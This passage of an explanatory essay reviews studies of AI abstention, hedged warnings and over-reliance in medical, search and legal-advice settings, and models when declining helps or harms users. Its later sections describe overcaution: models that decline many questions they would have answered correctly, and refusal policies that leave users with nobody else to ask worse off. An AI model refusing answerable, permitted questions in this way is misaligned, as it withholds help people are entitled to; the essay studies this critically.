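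| Conditions diagnosed when absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Conditions missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Showing the bad predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points. Withholding them recovered 5 of those points, and the remaining shortfall could be due to chance. Unneeded treatment returned to its original level, but missed treatment stayed 11 points higher than without the AI. Missed diagnoses also rose, by 7 points, though that rise was not statistically significant.

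When a patient did have a condition, the withheld prediction was usually a wrong "no". Clinicians who saw that wrong "no" missed 41% of the needed treatments, and those who saw the deferral missed 42%. For these patients, abstaining seems to have been no better than giving the wrong answer.

All the clinicians first judged the patients without AI, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference from that baseline. Neither can explain why the two AI groups missed the same number of treatments, because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to those groups.

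Selective prediction still looks worthwhile overall in this study. On the 107 predictions that the model got mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those in the selective group. Weighting the two sets by size gives roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction and 77% with the bad ones withheld. However, the researchers chose which predictions to withhold by checking them against the right answers. A real confidence score would withhold more good predictions and show more bad ones, especially where it does not reliably score bad predictions lower than good ones.

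### Reading a deferral as "no"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. Yet before seeing any deferrals, clinicians had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that a deferral was not evidence either way.

Another possible cause is that the model withheld only some of its predictions about a patient. A clinician might see high scores for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, and heart failure would then come to mind more easily. The study can't separate the two explanations. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, so they seem to have taken the message as information about the case.

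Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. That might mean people learn to read deferrals correctly. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

This was an online survey about one medical problem, so the 11-point increase is unlikely to carry over exactly to other tasks. The direction of the effect may also depend on how much the system withholds. Jabbour and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment on spotting animals in wildlife photographs. In that experiment, the AI gave either its whole answer or none of it, and deferring reduced the harm from its errors.

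When a chatbot declines a tenant's whole question, the situation is more like the wildlife experiment. It is more like the medical experiment if the chatbot explains the deadline for returning a deposit but leaves out the penalty for missing it because its confidence is low. The tenant might conclude that there is no penalty. It would be safer for the chatbot to say that there is a penalty but that it couldn't establish the amount.

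### Warnings for people who can check

A system can give a doubtful answer with a warning instead of withholding it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people in the US, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any source they liked. Some also saw answers with links from an AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

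People who saw no warnings agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. Among people who saw warnings, agreement was lower, at 74.8%, and accuracy was higher, at 72.8%. People without AI did about as well, at 74.2%, and nearly all of them searched the web. Impersonal warnings such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

The researchers placed the warnings at random, so a warning did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. It helped by making people more careful in general. In the group with first-person warnings, accuracy was 75.7% on questions with a warning and 73.6% on those without one, both well above the 63.9% accuracy among people who never saw a warning. People in this group were also less willing to use the system again, which is a drawback for the developer.

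Breaking the results down by whether the AI was right gives a rough idea of when each approach is best:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's answer was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, in the group with no warnings | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Answer with a first-person warning | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Compared with no AI, a plain answer adds 10.6 points when it is right and subtracts 31.7 when it is wrong. People therefore do better with it only if it has at least a 75% chance of being right, since 0.75 × 10.6 is about equal to 0.25 × 31.7. With a warning, a right answer adds 11.3 points and a wrong one subtracts 12.7, so the chance needed to break even falls to about 53%.

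These estimates are uncertain by several points. They also assume that people whose AI declines to answer behave like people who never had an AI, which was not true of the clinicians. Still, the estimates suggest that across a wide range of confidence levels, an answer with a warning is better than an answer without one or no answer, at least for people who can look things up.

### Warnings for people who can't

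Steyvers and colleagues found that matching a model's wording to its confidence helped people judge its answers but didn't help them answer the questions. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, using only their own knowledge and the model's explanation.

Without matched wording, participants could barely tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the model's own confidence. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

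The two experiments used different questions and models, so the contrast is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because a warning to look elsewhere is little use to people who have nowhere else to look. The warning may still help them choose a step they can undo. For example, a tenant who knows that "14 days" is doubtful can write to the landlord on day 20 instead of going to court.

### The same doubt in different words and languages

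The exact wording also matters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a study of how people respond to such phrases, found that people relied on the AI 52% of the time when its answer began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time when it began "I'm pretty confident it's", two phrases a developer might easily treat as interchangeable. The rates were 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may be noise.

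Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages. They showed each person hard geography questions, half in English and half in their other language, with only the opening words of an AI's reply. The person then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
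|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who relied on a strongly worded reply | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, hedged more in Japanese than in English, as people do when they write. But the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply when it was in Japanese. Hedges are so common in Japanese that they seem to work less well as warnings.

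The estimated chances apply only to strongly worded answers. GPT-4o hedged most of its answers in Japanese, so the estimates don't show that Japanese speakers rely on more wrong answers overall. The last row also combines reliance measured on geography questions with errors measured on a different set of exam questions.

Rathi and colleagues tested only languages with plenty of text and many available participants. No one knows whether a hedge works in Javanese or Yoruba, so a developer who translates an English warning can't assume it will make people equally cautious.

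### A lawyer, a queue or nobody

The value of abstaining depends on what the person does next. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone must take the right legal step by a deadline or lose $1,000, and a chatbot's answer has a 60% chance of being right. A person who follows the answer has an expected loss of 0.4 × $1,000 = $400.

If the chatbot declines, a person with a lawyer pays $100 for a short call and then has a 95% chance of acting correctly. A person with nobody to ask has to guess, with a 20% chance of being right. A third person can go to a free legal clinic, which is as reliable as the lawyer, but half of its appointments come too late, so people have to guess. That person's chance is (0.5 × 95%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 57.5%.

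| Person | Plain answer | Chatbot declines | Answer with a warning that half act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a lawyer | $400 | $150 | $275 |
| Waits for a free clinic | $400 | $425 | $413 |
| Has nobody to ask | $400 | $800 | $600 |

Declining saves the person with a lawyer $250 and costs the person with nobody $400. If every user were one or the other, declining would reduce the average loss only when more than 62% had a lawyer. The last column assumes that half the people who see the warning discard the answer and do what they would have done if the chatbot had declined.

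In general, let p be the chance that the chatbot's answer is right, q the person's chance of acting correctly without it, f the cost of getting other help and L the loss from acting wrongly. Declining is better when

$$(1-p)L > f + (1-q)L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < q - \frac{f}{L}$$

The chatbot should therefore answer the person with a lawyer only if its confidence is at least 85%, but it should answer the person with nobody if its confidence is at least 20%. Scoring rules that give every refusal zero points do not reflect this difference. With a penalty of three points per error, the matching threshold is 75%. The chatbot would then refuse to answer the person with nobody whenever its confidence was between 20% and 75%, even though those answers would leave them better off on average.

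The formula assumes that a wrong answer does no more damage than doing the wrong thing for any other reason, but some wrong answers do more. A tenant who sues too early may have to pay the landlord's court costs on top of waiting longer for the deposit. In the example, if acting on a wrong answer cost more than $2,000, declining to answer would be better even for the person with nobody to ask, because 0.4 × $2,000 is $800.

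Real systems may also withhold answers that are much more likely to be right. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that giving models an "Unknown" option made them decline many more questions, most of which they answered correctly without that option. Those who lose these answers may be among the people with the fewest alternatives, like the Javanese speakers whose correctly understood requests fell below a threshold, or the patients with short records whose diagnoses a system never marked as reliable.

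### Warning or withholding

In the example, answering with a warning can leave everyone at least as well off as either of the other policies would. If the person with a lawyer calls the lawyer and the others use the answer anyway, their expected losses are $150, $400 and $400. For this to work, people have to notice the warning, understand it in their own language and know what help they can get. The model's confidence also has to be roughly accurate for that kind of question. If a model is 80% confident in answers that are right 35% of the time, the warning won't appear where people need it.

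Withholding an answer makes more sense when people ignore warnings and a mistake would be hard to undo. In the medical search experiment, people who saw a warning on a wrong answer were right 52.0% of the time, still well below the 64.7% accuracy of people who had no AI. But withholding protects people only if they can get reliable help in time and don't mistake the missing answer for a "no". Most chatbot users in the UK legal survey also consulted other sources, though the survey doesn't show whether those sources would have been enough without the chatbot.

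The rare-disease design that Jiang and colleagues propose abstains only partly. It withholds its endorsement but still shows the list of possible diseases. The list is a useful starting point for a specialist who can order more tests, but a patient reading it at home has no way to narrow it down.

A chatbot usually isn't told which kind of person it is answering, but it can ask. It could ask the Wyoming tenant whether they have a lawyer or can reach a legal aid office this week, and give them the link to the court's form either way.
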